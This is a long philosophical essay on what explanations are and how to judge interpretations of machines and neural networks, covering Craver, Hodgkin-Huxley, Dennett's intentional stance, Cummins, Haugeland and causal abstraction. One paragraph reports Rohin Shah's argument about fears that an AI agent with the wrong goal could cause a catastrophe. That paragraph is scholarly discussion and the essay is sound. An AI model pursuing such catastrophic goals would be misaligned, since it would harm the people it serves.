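People who agree that explanations give causes may disagree about what a cause is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms disagree about this. Some follow Salmon in defining causation by contact and the transmission of marks, others treat activities as basic, and others define causation by what would have happened if things had been different.

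### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Craver's main concern is the difference between a model that fits a phenomenon and one that shows its mechanism, the organised parts and activities that produce it. His central case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a nerve cell sends a signal. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for it, based on experiments with a giant nerve fibre from a squid. They gave the current across the cell's membrane as

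I = C dV/dt + *g*_K *n*⁴(V − V_K) + *g*_Na *m*³*h*(V − V_Na) + *g*_L(V − V_L).

Here V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three *g*s measure how easily potassium, sodium and a small leakage current can pass when their routes are fully open. Each current stops when V reaches the matching value (V_K, V_Na or V_L). The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with the voltage, at rates that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements.

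One can picture *n* as the chance that a particle in the membrane is in the right position, where potassium flows only if four such particles are all in position. When *n* is 0.5, the flow is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent of its maximum. When *n* is 0.9, it is about 66 per cent. The fourth power gives the slow start and steep rise that the experiments had shown. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that equations of a very different form could probably have described the data equally well. They thought that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, though not by enough to justify the complication.

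Craver concludes that these equations describe the membrane's changes very accurately but do not explain how the membrane produces them. To explain the changes, researchers had to discover channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. The potassium channel turned out to have four matching parts, so the picture behind *n*⁴ was close to the truth, though the equations' fit alone could not have shown this.

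The equations do better on Woodward's test. Hodgkin and Huxley intervened by using electronics to hold the membrane's voltage at chosen values while they measured the current. Their equations correctly describe what the membrane would do at a different voltage, so they identify a cause, though not how it works. Craver can accept much of this. He places models on a range from pure description, through sketches with gaps, to full mechanisms, and he thinks filling the gaps lets people answer more questions about what would happen if a part changed.

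Craver also distinguishes several uses of the word "explain". A lecturer called Jon can explain the action potential to his class, and the flow of sodium and potassium ions can explain it too. Yet it sounds wrong to say that Jon and the ions explain it, because Jon describes the action potential while the ions produce it. Craver calls the ions an *ontic* explanation, one that consists of things in the world rather than words or thoughts. Salmon wrote that explanations of this kind "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the same idea in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks operate internally.

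For Craver, a lecture or model explains something only if it correctly describes the ontic explanation, meaning the real causes. If Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, students who follow every word and repeat it in the exam have only an illusion of understanding. Doctors were in a similar position when they blamed stomach ulcers on stress. That account was easy to follow, but researchers later found that a bacterium was responsible.

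### Models with gears

People on LessWrong often ask whether a model has "gears", an expression from Valentine's 2017 post *Gears in understanding*. The post starts with a box that hides all but the first and last of a row of gears. Someone turns the first gear anticlockwise. Joe, who has looked inside, says that the last one will turn clockwise, and a person who sees only the outside may as well believe him. But if the lid comes off and there are five gears in a row, the last must turn the same way as the first, because neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. Either this picture of the gears is wrong or Joe is, no matter how many people agree with him.

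Valentine offers three tests for gears. How much else would we learn if the model turned out to be false? How hard is it to imagine that the model is right but one part of it is different? If we forgot one part, could we work it out from the rest? A pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 only because the teacher said so gets 43 but does badly on these tests. If they forgot the rule, they could not work it out from anything else they knew. A pupil who sees that 5 and 8 make one ten and three units could work it out, because they would realise that the extra ten had to go somewhere.

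John Wentworth, who developed the idea on the same forum, contrasts models with gears with black boxes. A model has gears if someone could refute it by opening the system, even though it predicted all of the system's outward behaviour correctly. Suppose the first gear in a row has 20 teeth and the last has 40. With one 30-tooth gear between them, the last gear turns at

(20/30) × (30/40) = 1/2

of the speed of the first. With three gears between them, of 30, 25 and 50 teeth, it turns at

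(20/30) × (30/25) × (25/50) × (50/40) = 1/2.

The direction is also the same in both boxes, because each has an odd number of gears. A formula fitted to a million measurements of the outer gears would give correct predictions for both boxes without showing which was which.

Wentworth's economic example is the Phillips curve. In nearly a century of British data, wages had risen fastest when unemployment was low, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting inflation. In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman predicted that this policy would stop working once people came to expect the inflation, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Friedman, who had defended unrealistic assumptions in 1953, made this correct prediction by considering what workers and employers would do.

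Valentine treats gears as a property of the model, separate from how well it matches the world, so a model can have parts that constrain one another tightly and still be wrong. Gears resemble Deutsch's requirement that explanations be hard to vary in this respect. Craver would accept a model with gears as an explanation only if the gears were really there. The tests are still useful to him, because a failed prediction from such a model is informative. If the fifth gear turns clockwise when the model predicted otherwise, something specific must be wrong, such as one of the gears sliding up and down instead of turning.

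### From the explanation to the model to the world

Scientists often train a neural network (*h*) to predict a phenomenon (*f*), then use a separate method to produce an explanation (*g*) of the network, hoping to learn about the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this reasoning has a gap. Scientists check whether the network is reliable by comparing the predictions of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing *g* with *h*. Neither check compares how *h* works with how *f* works, so passing both, or even stricter versions of them, cannot establish that *g* describes how *f* works.

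Their first case comes from work by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. Maps of the regions that influenced them correctly showed that they relied partly on the image edges and on the markers that label left and right. When the researchers exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative image, the networks' outputs shifted much more than when they exchanged equally large patches chosen at random. The edges and markers were a clue to the diagnosis because the positive images had come from different sources than the negative ones. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

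Testing at new hospitals revealed that fault, but it could not reveal every fault of this kind. Suppose that staff at every hospital available for testing always position sick patients differently from healthy ones for the X-ray. A network that responds to position would then make the same predictions at those hospitals as one that responds to disease. Telling the two apart would require an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Since no hospital would have such an image, researchers would have to create it, perhaps by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray without changing the position.

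Even if a model always predicts a system's behaviour correctly, an accurate account of how the model works may not describe how the system works. For example, a clerk might add by the school method while two machines predict every answer the clerk gives. One machine carries a 1 when the clerk does, while the other looks up stored answers. Each machine can be described accurately, but only the description of the first also fits the clerk. Someone who had the first machine and assumed that the clerk worked the same way would be right by luck.

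Oh and Jin conclude that the two checks cannot justify a true belief if a false one would pass them equally well. That is too strong as a general principle, because we are justified in relying on a good thermometer even though it occasionally gives a wrong reading that looks just like a right one. But a good thermometer has a record of matching actual temperatures. Nobody has a comparable record of how often accurate networks work in the same way as the things they predict, and Oh and Jin, following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, think that these networks ordinarily don't. Without such a record, evidence that a network works in the same way as the phenomenon has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or experiments on it.

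Some researchers build causal assumptions into a network so that it must share the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the assumptions, not from the two checks. They accept that a faithful account of a reliable network can suggest hypotheses worth testing, provided there is outside knowledge to judge them by. In an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Oh was more hopeful about such methods but still required empirical validation to constrain the interpretation.

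Predictive accuracy can also get lost between a network and its explanation. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. People use such a stand-in, called a *surrogate*, because it is easier to read. Eshbaugh measured each fit by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for:

| Model | Compared with | R² |
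|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The network's outputs | 0.92 |
| Network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate | Actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the costs worse than an equally simple model built without using the network. The network's advantage over a linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, the surrogate matched the network about equally well for middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of roughly 0.65. Yet it predicted prices less accurately than the network in middle-income areas and more accurately in high-income areas, where the network had no training data. These are two small experiments with one kind of surrogate, but one clear case is enough to show that matching a network closely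 does not guarantee accurate predictions about the world.

### Can complexity defeat an explanation?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a phenomenon stays just as explainable however complex its explanation becomes. This *indefeasibility thesis* contradicts what people who build AI systems often assume, that a system becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex.

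Erasmus and colleagues defend the thesis by going through several accounts of explanation. If an event follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred narrower laws that together imply that law, so it can still be explained in Hempel's sense. Salmon's network of causal processes and interactions is still causal when it has more of them, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Their main example is a neural network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. Someone could deduce the category it assigned to an image from all its connections and weights and the numbers that make up the image. Erasmus and colleagues count this as an explanation, although hardly anyone could follow it. They hold that complexity can prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not prevent explanation.

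They could have reached this conclusion immediately by using Craver's ontic sense of explanation, since every existing network has causes for what it does. They chose not to because people who call for explainable AI want an account that someone can give, and are not asking whether causes exist.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes, known or unknown, because every output has causes. If an explanation is a true description of those causes, Páez denies that anyone can always provide one for a large network. One of his weaker arguments is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would give similar predictions. That is a good reason not to infer the weights from the outputs, but someone who has the network's file can read them directly.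 The problem remains only for outsiders when a company will not show them the file.

His objection to treating the weights as laws is better. Hempel said that a law cannot be a mere conjunction of particular facts, and a list of weights looks like one. The deduction can still work if the weights are counted among the particular circumstances and the general premises describe how the computer carries out its program. But then the laws are about computers in general, and nearly everything specific to the mammogram network is in the list of weights.

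Páez also argues that the nodes in a network are mathematical items, so talk of signals passing between them is only an analogy, and the real causal processes are in the hardware. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Salmon, because numbers don't carry marks through space. It matters less on Woodward's account, because an engineer can set one value in a running network to zero and observe whether the output changes. Páez asks why Erasmus and colleagues did not use Woodward's theory. They had set it aside because it favours deeper or more satisfying explanations, and they did not want such preferences to decide whether something is explainable at all. Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" for AI and ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it. For that purpose he accepts simplified surrogates that are not strictly true, which puts him much closer to de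 Regt than to Craver.

Prasetya (2022) accepts the thesis for the accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues considered, but rejects it for Philip Kitcher's, on which scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A huge description that fits one network adds a complicated pattern and accounts for very little else. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a derivation from such a pattern is a poor explanation but still an explanation. This is a generous reading of Kitcher, who reserved the "explanatory store" for the set of derivations that unifies our beliefs best.

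### A true account that nobody can use

The mammogram network uses a design called ResNet-18, which in its standard form has about 11.7 million weights and performs about 1.8 billion multiplications for each image. A person who checked one multiplication a second, without stopping, would need 57 years. A printout of every step for one patient's mammogram would be true and would contain all the causes of the result at the level of the program.

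Craver's own standards give a reason to fault the printout. He holds that an explanatory text should include all the relevant factors and no others. If the patient asks why the network classed her tissue as dense rather than fatty, many of the weights may make no difference to the answer. The printout gives the causes correctly, but it doesn't mark which weights do make a difference.

If every weight matters, Craver would say that the result has an explanation we may never understand, and in the ontic sense he is right. The printout has an advantage over an oracle that only gives answers, because an engineer can examine one layer, change a value and work out the effect on the next. Engineers use the plans of large machines this way, though no one has the whole plan in mind. Researchers may also be able to shorten the account truthfully through causal abstraction, which groups many small parts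 into a few large ones whose causal relations still hold.

If no part of the printout were usable and no shorter version were true, it would be an explanation only in the sense that it correctly recorded why the network behaved as it did. People would be as puzzled as before. Calling it an explanation does little harm among philosophers who have agreed on Craver's sense of the word. But the printout would be a bad answer to the patient, who would have the whole truth about the causes and still be unable to tell whether the network had responded to her tissue or to a label at the edge of the film.

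## Explaining a machine by what its states mean

The printout of the mammogram network contains every number in the calculation, but no key to what they stand for. If some stood for dense tissue and others for a label on the film, a patient with the key could begin to find out which had led to her result.

A *syntactic description* covers a system's parts, its states and the rules for changing them, but not what they mean. A *semantic interpretation* assigns meanings, such as numbers or beliefs, to the items in that description. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a good explanation of a machine needs both. A version of the adding box with lamps shows how the two fit together.

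### Lamps and numbers

Suppose the box has three rows of four lamps. A user sets the top two rows, and the box then sets the bottom one. Writing 1 for lit and 0 for dark, if the user sets the top rows to 0101 and 0011, the bottom row shows 1000.

An engineer opens the box and works out its rule. The box processes the columns one at a time, from right to left. The result in each column depends on its two upper lamps and a hidden switch, which is off at first. If exactly one or all three are on, the bottom lamp lights. If two or three are on, the switch is on for the next column, and otherwise it is off.

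With 0101 and 0011, both upper lamps in the right-hand column are on, so the bottom lamp stays dark and the switch goes on. In each of the next two columns, one upper lamp and the switch are on, with the same result. In the left-hand column only the switch is on, so the bottom lamp lights. The rule predicts the bottom row for every setting, and someone could apply it without suspecting that the box has anything to do with arithmetic.

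Now suppose that a lit lamp is worth 8, 4, 2 or 1, depending on its column, from left to right. This is ordinary binary notation. The top rows stand for 5 and 3, the bottom row stands for 8, and 5 + 3 = 8. If *g* is the box's rule and *I* is the *interpretation map*, which takes each row of lamps to the number it stands for, then

*I*(*g*(x, y)) = *I*(x) + *I*(y).

The box satisfies the *commuting condition* because running it and then reading the result gives the same number as reading the two inputs and then adding them.

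Someone might instead read the rows backwards, so that the lamps are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 from left to right. The same lamps would then stand for 10, 12 and 1. The condition fails because 10 + 12 is 22, not 1. The lamps behave as before, but the claim that they stand for these numbers and that the box adds them is false.

A single success would not have proved the claim true. With 0100 and 0011, the box shows 0111, which is correct under both the usual reading (4 + 3 = 7) and the backward reading (2 + 12 = 14). In 120 of the 256 possible settings, the switch is still on after the last column, and the box has no lamp to show it. In the other 136, the usual reading always gives a correct sum, but the backward reading does so only in the 81 where no column has two lit lamps.

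This is because, under the engineer's rule, the box in effect exchanges two lamps in one column for one lamp in the column to the left whenever the switch goes on. On the usual reading, the new lamp is worth twice as much as each lamp it replaces, so the total stays the same. On the backward reading, it is worth half as much, so the total falls. In the first example, the box exchanges two 8s for a 4, two 4s for a 2 and two 2s for a 1. These exchanges reduce the total by 12, 6 and 3, so 22 becomes 1. Both the rule and the key are needed to explain why a box that only switches lamps on and off gets its sums right.

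### Symbols that keep their meaning

The philosopher Robert Cummins explained adding machines this way in "Interpretational Semantics", a chapter of his 1989 book *Meaning and Mental Representation*. He asked how a machine can add, given that addition relates numbers and numbers are not states of any machine. His answer was that the machine *satisfies* a function from button presses to displays, which are physical events. It thereby *instantiates* addition if some interpretation of the presses and displays meets the commuting condition.

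The labels on the buttons don't settle which interpretation is right. If somebody had mixed up the labels and crossed the display wires, we could find out what each button stood for by looking for an interpretation on which the machine adds. We can call the labels wrong only because the buttons have a meaning in the machine that doesn't depend on the labels. Cummins concluded that, although in one sense the machine adds because it represents numbers, in a more important sense it represents numbers because it adds.

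A designer's intentions don't settle what a machine's state represents. A programmer may mean a certain list in a bridge-playing program to represent the opponent's cards, but according to Cummins it doesn't represent them unless the program uses it in a way that keeps it matched to those cards. Galileo's use of the area of a triangle to represent the distance a steadily accelerating body travels meets this condition. If the body goes from rest to 20 metres per second in four seconds, the triangle has perpendicular sides of 4 and 20 and an area of 40, and the body travels 40 metres. Had he read the area as the body's final speed, he would have been right only for journeys lasting two seconds.

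Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, invented a case that shows how much a good interpretation can reveal. A machine prints strings such as =5=1÷ and 71÷92×, which look like nonsense if the signs have their usual meanings. The machine uses fifteen signs, which can be matched to the usual fifteen meanings in more than a trillion ways. Almost all of these produce more nonsense or false equations. In one of them, "=" means one, "5" means plus, "1" means equals and "÷" means two, so the first string means 1 + 1 = 2. The second means 9 = 27 ÷ 3, and Haugeland's other four examples also come out true.

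The successful interpretation also helps predict what the machine will print. If it has printed 7401, the next sign is hard to predict from the signs alone. Under this interpretation they mean "9 − 6 =", so the next sign should be "×", which stands for three. Someone who cares only about prediction therefore has a good reason to want the interpretation.

Haugeland compared a formal system to a game with pieces, a starting position and legal moves. The rules of algebra are like legal moves. A person can cancel the same term from both sides of an equation by looking only at the marks on the page, and if the first equation is true, the new one will be true too. Mathematicians and logicians choose rules that have this property, so anyone who follows the syntax correctly can preserve truth without considering the semantics.

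Haugeland thought symbol-processing machines removed an old obstacle to explaining thought. Reasoning depends on what thoughts mean, so it had seemed to require a little person in the head who understood them, and that person's thinking would then need explaining too. A machine can process symbols in ways that fit their meanings without containing anything that understands them.

The standard for a good interpretation is much less exact outside mathematics. A machine that holds conversations asks questions and makes jokes, which are neither true nor false, so Haugeland could require only that its outputs make reasonable sense given its inputs and other outputs. For instance, if a symbol appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it probably doesn't mean "flaming giraffe". He knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and considered this one of the deepest problems in cognitive science.

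### What a reading adds to a forecast

If the hidden switch in the lamp box gets stuck in the off position, 0101 and 0011 give 0110. A formal description can fit the damaged machine perfectly, as with the cut carry wire in the first adding box, so calling this result a mistake requires a standard from outside the description. In *Computational Intention*, Turner takes that standard from a specification that people treat as governing the device. Experiments can then test whether the device meets the specification.

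What counts as a mistake therefore depends on the standard in use. Haugeland's example is a chess program with a rule never to trade its queen for a pawn. The program can follow this rule perfectly and still miss a sacrifice that would have won the game.

An interpretation also lets one account cover different hardware. *Pondering computation in the real world* describes a home-made circuit with switches and lights and a machine that uses marbles, both of which add binary numbers. A formal description can cover some of these cases without mentioning meaning, but only when the positions in one system match those in the other. Haugeland shows that peg solitaire is formally the same as a game in which a player moves 33 dominoes between two baskets, although neither game is about anything. A box with decimal wheels and a box with binary lamps both add, even though they go through different steps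 to reach a sum.

The interpretation also gives a reason for the output, which is 1000 because the inputs stand for 5 and 3, and these add up to 8. A shopkeeper can relate this reason to prices, but he could not do the same with a fact about switches. In terms of Marr's three levels, an interpretation map shows how a law of arithmetic at the top level applies to the hardware at the bottom. For example, Marr's requirement that buying nothing should cost nothing corresponds to the fact that an entirely dark row in the lamp box leaves the other row unchanged.

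### The Martians and the stockbroker

When we explain people by what their states mean, the states are their beliefs and goals. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed that computers and people have a level of organisation above circuits and programs, at which a system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body. The main law at this level is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. We use this law when we expect somebody to fix a car because he knows about cars, and we don't need to know how his brain stores that knowledge. Newell regarded the level as real but approximate. For example, the law doesn't explain why someone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 has written 5.

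In his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that some regularities can be stated only in terms of what a system's states mean. A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A physiologist might in principle predict the same movement from the pedestrian's nerves and muscles. But another person might hear the crash, or learn of it from a child, and dial with the other hand. These cases share no useful physical description. They belong together because in each a person believes that somebody needs help and knows which number to call.

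Dennett has the best-known version of this argument. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and *True Believers* (1981) sets out three strategies for predicting what something will do. A cook takes the *physical stance* when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone takes the *design stance* when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. This prediction could fail if somebody pumped the clock full of liquid helium. Dennett recommended the *intentional stance* for chess computers. It involves working out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, and predicting that the system will act accordingly.

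Dennett counts something as a believer only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew it would, and invented the belief and desire to match.

His main example suggests that prediction is not enough, although this position sounds like the view that it is. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have ordered the shares with different movements and words, or someone else could have placed the order, and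 the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, even though their predictions are perfect.

Dennett then has a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after they watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her side of the conversation makes clear that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate such things as how the car slows at a junction five miles away and so misses another vehicle, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

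The Martians could calculate what the market would do if the broker used his other hand, and repeat this for as many variations as they liked. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can therefore reply that they lack only a shorter method, but the separate results wouldn't show them why so many different movements lead to the same outcome. Dennett admits that the story of the contest has a flaw, because the Martian already treats its human opponent as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that beings who communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards one another.

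### The two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) imagines ordinary scientists in much the same position as the Martians. A copper wire connects box A, which has buttons *a* and *b*, to box B, which has red, green and amber lights. In billions of trials, *a* makes the red light flash and *b* makes the green light flash. The amber light never flashes.

The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. Box B contains a supercomputer that performs a few billion operations on each string before a light flashes. The scientists can trace every step. If they change just one bit of a string from box A, the amber light almost always comes on. But they can't find what the strings that trigger the red light have in common, and they can't tell which light a new string will trigger without working through everything box B would do with it.

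They open box A and find a supercomputer of a different make, running a different program. It reads a clock before generating each string, which explains why the strings vary. They also find that about once in a billion presses, button *a* produces a green string or button *b* produces a red one.

Then Al and Bo, the two programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each has spent years filling a database with truths about the world. Button *a* makes Al's machine choose a sentence that is true according to its database and send it in English, using a standard code for letters. Button *b* makes it send a false one. Bo's machine translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own data. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the string is not a proper English sentence. Anybody can now get red by encoding "Houses are bigger than peanuts", or green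 by encoding "New York is the capital of Spain".

Some philosophers in the fable object that the red strings are not exactly the true ones, because the databases contain mistakes. A box from 1992 would presumably still flash red for "The solar system has nine planets". A red string is better defined as a fairly short English sentence that box B treats as true. Others insist that redness must really be a very complicated syntactic property. Dennett accepts that there is such a property, since box B responds only to bits, but he calls it "utterly inscrutable". He challenges anyone to specify the red strings in a compact and explanatory way without mentioning meaning.

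The agreement between the boxes is a good reason to side with him. A full trace of box A explains why it sent a certain string, and a full trace of box B explains why that string made the red light flash. But even after a billion such pairs, the agreement between two machines with different hardware and programs would still look like a coincidence. Knowing that both databases describe the same world explains the agreement. It also explains the rare exceptions, if they occur where the databases disagree.

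The blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, adds a stranger who arrives before anyone knows the secret and predicts the colours of new strings with 95 per cent accuracy. He has probably found the rule. It is far less likely that he has memorised the circuits and is simulating them on paper, in which case he would understand the boxes no better than the scientists do. Accurate prediction can therefore be strong evidence that someone understands a system.

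### One mechanism or many

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a system as simple as a thermostat. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, wanted a stricter rule for when to explain a system by its goals. He argued that a goal-based account is justified if it covers a class of cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If one does, it should replace the goal-based account because it is more basic.

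The thermostat fails this test. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70. This description mentions no goal, yet it covers all the same behaviour as saying that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees. A chameleon catching flies may look more like a creature with beliefs and desires. Bennett thinks most people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if it turned out that one simple mechanism linked the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue.

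Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it notices a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. To test whether the animal is trying to avoid leopards, Bennett would give it other evidence of a leopard, without the smell, in situations where the usual movement wouldn't help. The animal might need some trials to learn about these situations. If it then climbs, hides or keeps still, as each situation requires, the cases share only signs of a leopard and behaviour likely to avoid one, so the goal of avoiding leopards is the only explanation that covers them all.

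Donald Davidson took Bennett's condition to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind them. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone has found it. He also accepted that each piece of behaviour, taken separately, has a deeper chemical explanation. Beliefs and desires explain what the separate pieces have in common, so his view is compatible with every movement having physical causes.

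A similar test gives a mixed result for the lamp box. We need arithmetic to unite the box with machines that use wheels or marbles, but not to unite the box's own settings, because the engineer's rule already covers them all.

### Are meanings only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that meanings play a smaller part in such explanations than they seem to. She thinks a theory of how a system computes should give the mathematical function, the mechanism that computes it, and the facts about the system's surroundings that make the function useful. She considers the claim that the system's states represent edges or prices only a "gloss", which helps people connect the theory with the ability they wanted to explain.

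Marr's theory of how vision finds edges is one of her main examples. A simplified version takes the brightness along a line, say 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, and calculates the differences between neighbours, which are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. It then calculates the differences between those, which are 0, 40, −40, 0. The change from plus to minus marks the place where the brightness jumps, which is often the edge of an object. If the original numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the same calculation would mark a sudden noise, and nobody would say that the device was detecting edges.

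This objection does not affect most of the lamp example. Egan keeps the mathematical function in the theory, so she can accept that the rows stand for 5 and 3. She would treat the further claim that they stand for prices as a gloss, and an engineer can explain why the box shows 1000 without mentioning prices.

The two black boxes are harder for Egan to account for. Box B's responses also form a mathematical function, but a table of it would need a line for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, a number with 3,011 digits. Egan could say that people need to talk about truth here only because they can't manage such a table. But the table would not explain why the boxes agree. Explaining their agreement requires relating the strings in both databases to houses, peanuts and Spain, and it is hard to see how this relation differs from meaning.

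Egan's view seems most plausible for parts that would work equally well elsewhere. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as easily regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more connections it has, the fewer other places it could work, and the fewer interpretations fit. Some writers go much further and suggest, as Gualtiero Piccinini notes in *Computing Mechanisms*, that any system can be described as performing any computation.

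### Why a successful reading should go on working

In an online discussion of Dennett's view, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection. People who fear that an AI system will cause a catastrophe expect it to do something new, and often argue that it will do so because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent only means being predictable from beliefs and desires, the evidence that the system is an agent comes from situations in which no catastrophe happened. Shah asked why predictions made this way should still be reliable when the predicted outcome is human extinction. He thought an answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's internal workings, trends across many systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

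A defender of Dennett replied that we can also require an account of a system's beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour in new situations. This requirement is sensible, but the defender agreed that explaining why any account meets it would take further assumptions about how the system works.

Dennett distinguished between knowing how to use a strategy and knowing why it works. If astrology could predict some people's lives, we could learn the method from astrologers and still not know why it worked. He thought the intentional stance works on people because evolution has made them largely rational, though this doesn't explain how their brains produce that rationality.

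For the lamp box, the explanation is complete. The binary reading works because each exchange replaces two lamps with one worth twice as much. This gives us a reason to trust the reading at untried settings and shows where it will fail. If the top rows are 1000 and 1000, the last exchange needs a fifth lamp, which the box doesn't have. The bottom row stays dark, and 8 + 8 comes out as 0. Someone who had checked only sums up to 15 would have found the binary reading correct every time and had no warning of the failure.

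## Formal tests of an interpretation and how they can become trivial

The lamp box passes an exact test, because running it and then reading the lamps gives the same number as reading the inputs and then adding. Researchers have written similar tests for states that might represent beliefs and for neural networks that might be carrying out an algorithm. Passing such a test supports an interpretation only if wrong interpretations fail, and some of these tests accept almost any interpretation.

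### States that stand for beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs. The machine's present state and latest input determine the probability of each next state. An interpretation consists of a set of hypotheses about the outside world, a model φ that gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis, and an interpretation map ψ that assigns a belief to every state of the machine. A belief here is a probability for each hypothesis.

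In the simplest case, the true hypothesis never changes. The interpretation is then consistent if

ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σₖ φ(s | k) ψ(k | y)

whenever an input s that the belief at y allows for can take the machine from state y to state y′. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, which here revises the probability of a hypothesis h after the input s. So letting the machine change state and then reading off its belief must give the same result as reading off its belief and then revising it by Bayes' rule.

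One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. Suppose the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If 0 stands for even odds, 2 stands for odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. Another head moves the counter to 3, which stands for odds of 8 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

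An interpretation can fail this test. If noise could send the counter from any number to any other after any input, every number would have to stand for the same belief, so nobody could interpret the machine as learning anything.

But a machine may pass under several interpretations. If the two possible coins land heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time, each head triples the odds, and a count of 2 stands for a probability of 9/10 instead of 4/5. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's internal dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They also do not require the beliefs to fit the machine's surroundings. A shop could use the same counter to track customers, adding one when someone enters and subtracting one when someone leaves, and the counter would still pass as a reasoner about coins.

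*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent earns rewards by acting in an environment it cannot fully observe. To pass Biehl and Virgo's test, a machine must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and take the best action given those beliefs and a stated goal. They assume that we already know the system's physical dynamics and ask whether talk of beliefs and goals is consistent with them, whereas Dennett asked whether such talk helps us predict the system.

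### Swapping parts between two runs

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it is for any system to implement a computation. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. A map τ takes states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

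τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network and run it, the translated result must match what the algorithm gives under the corresponding intervention. The test for the lamp box covered only runs without interventions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not show where each of the algorithm's variables is located in the network. A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of parts, with no overlap between groups.

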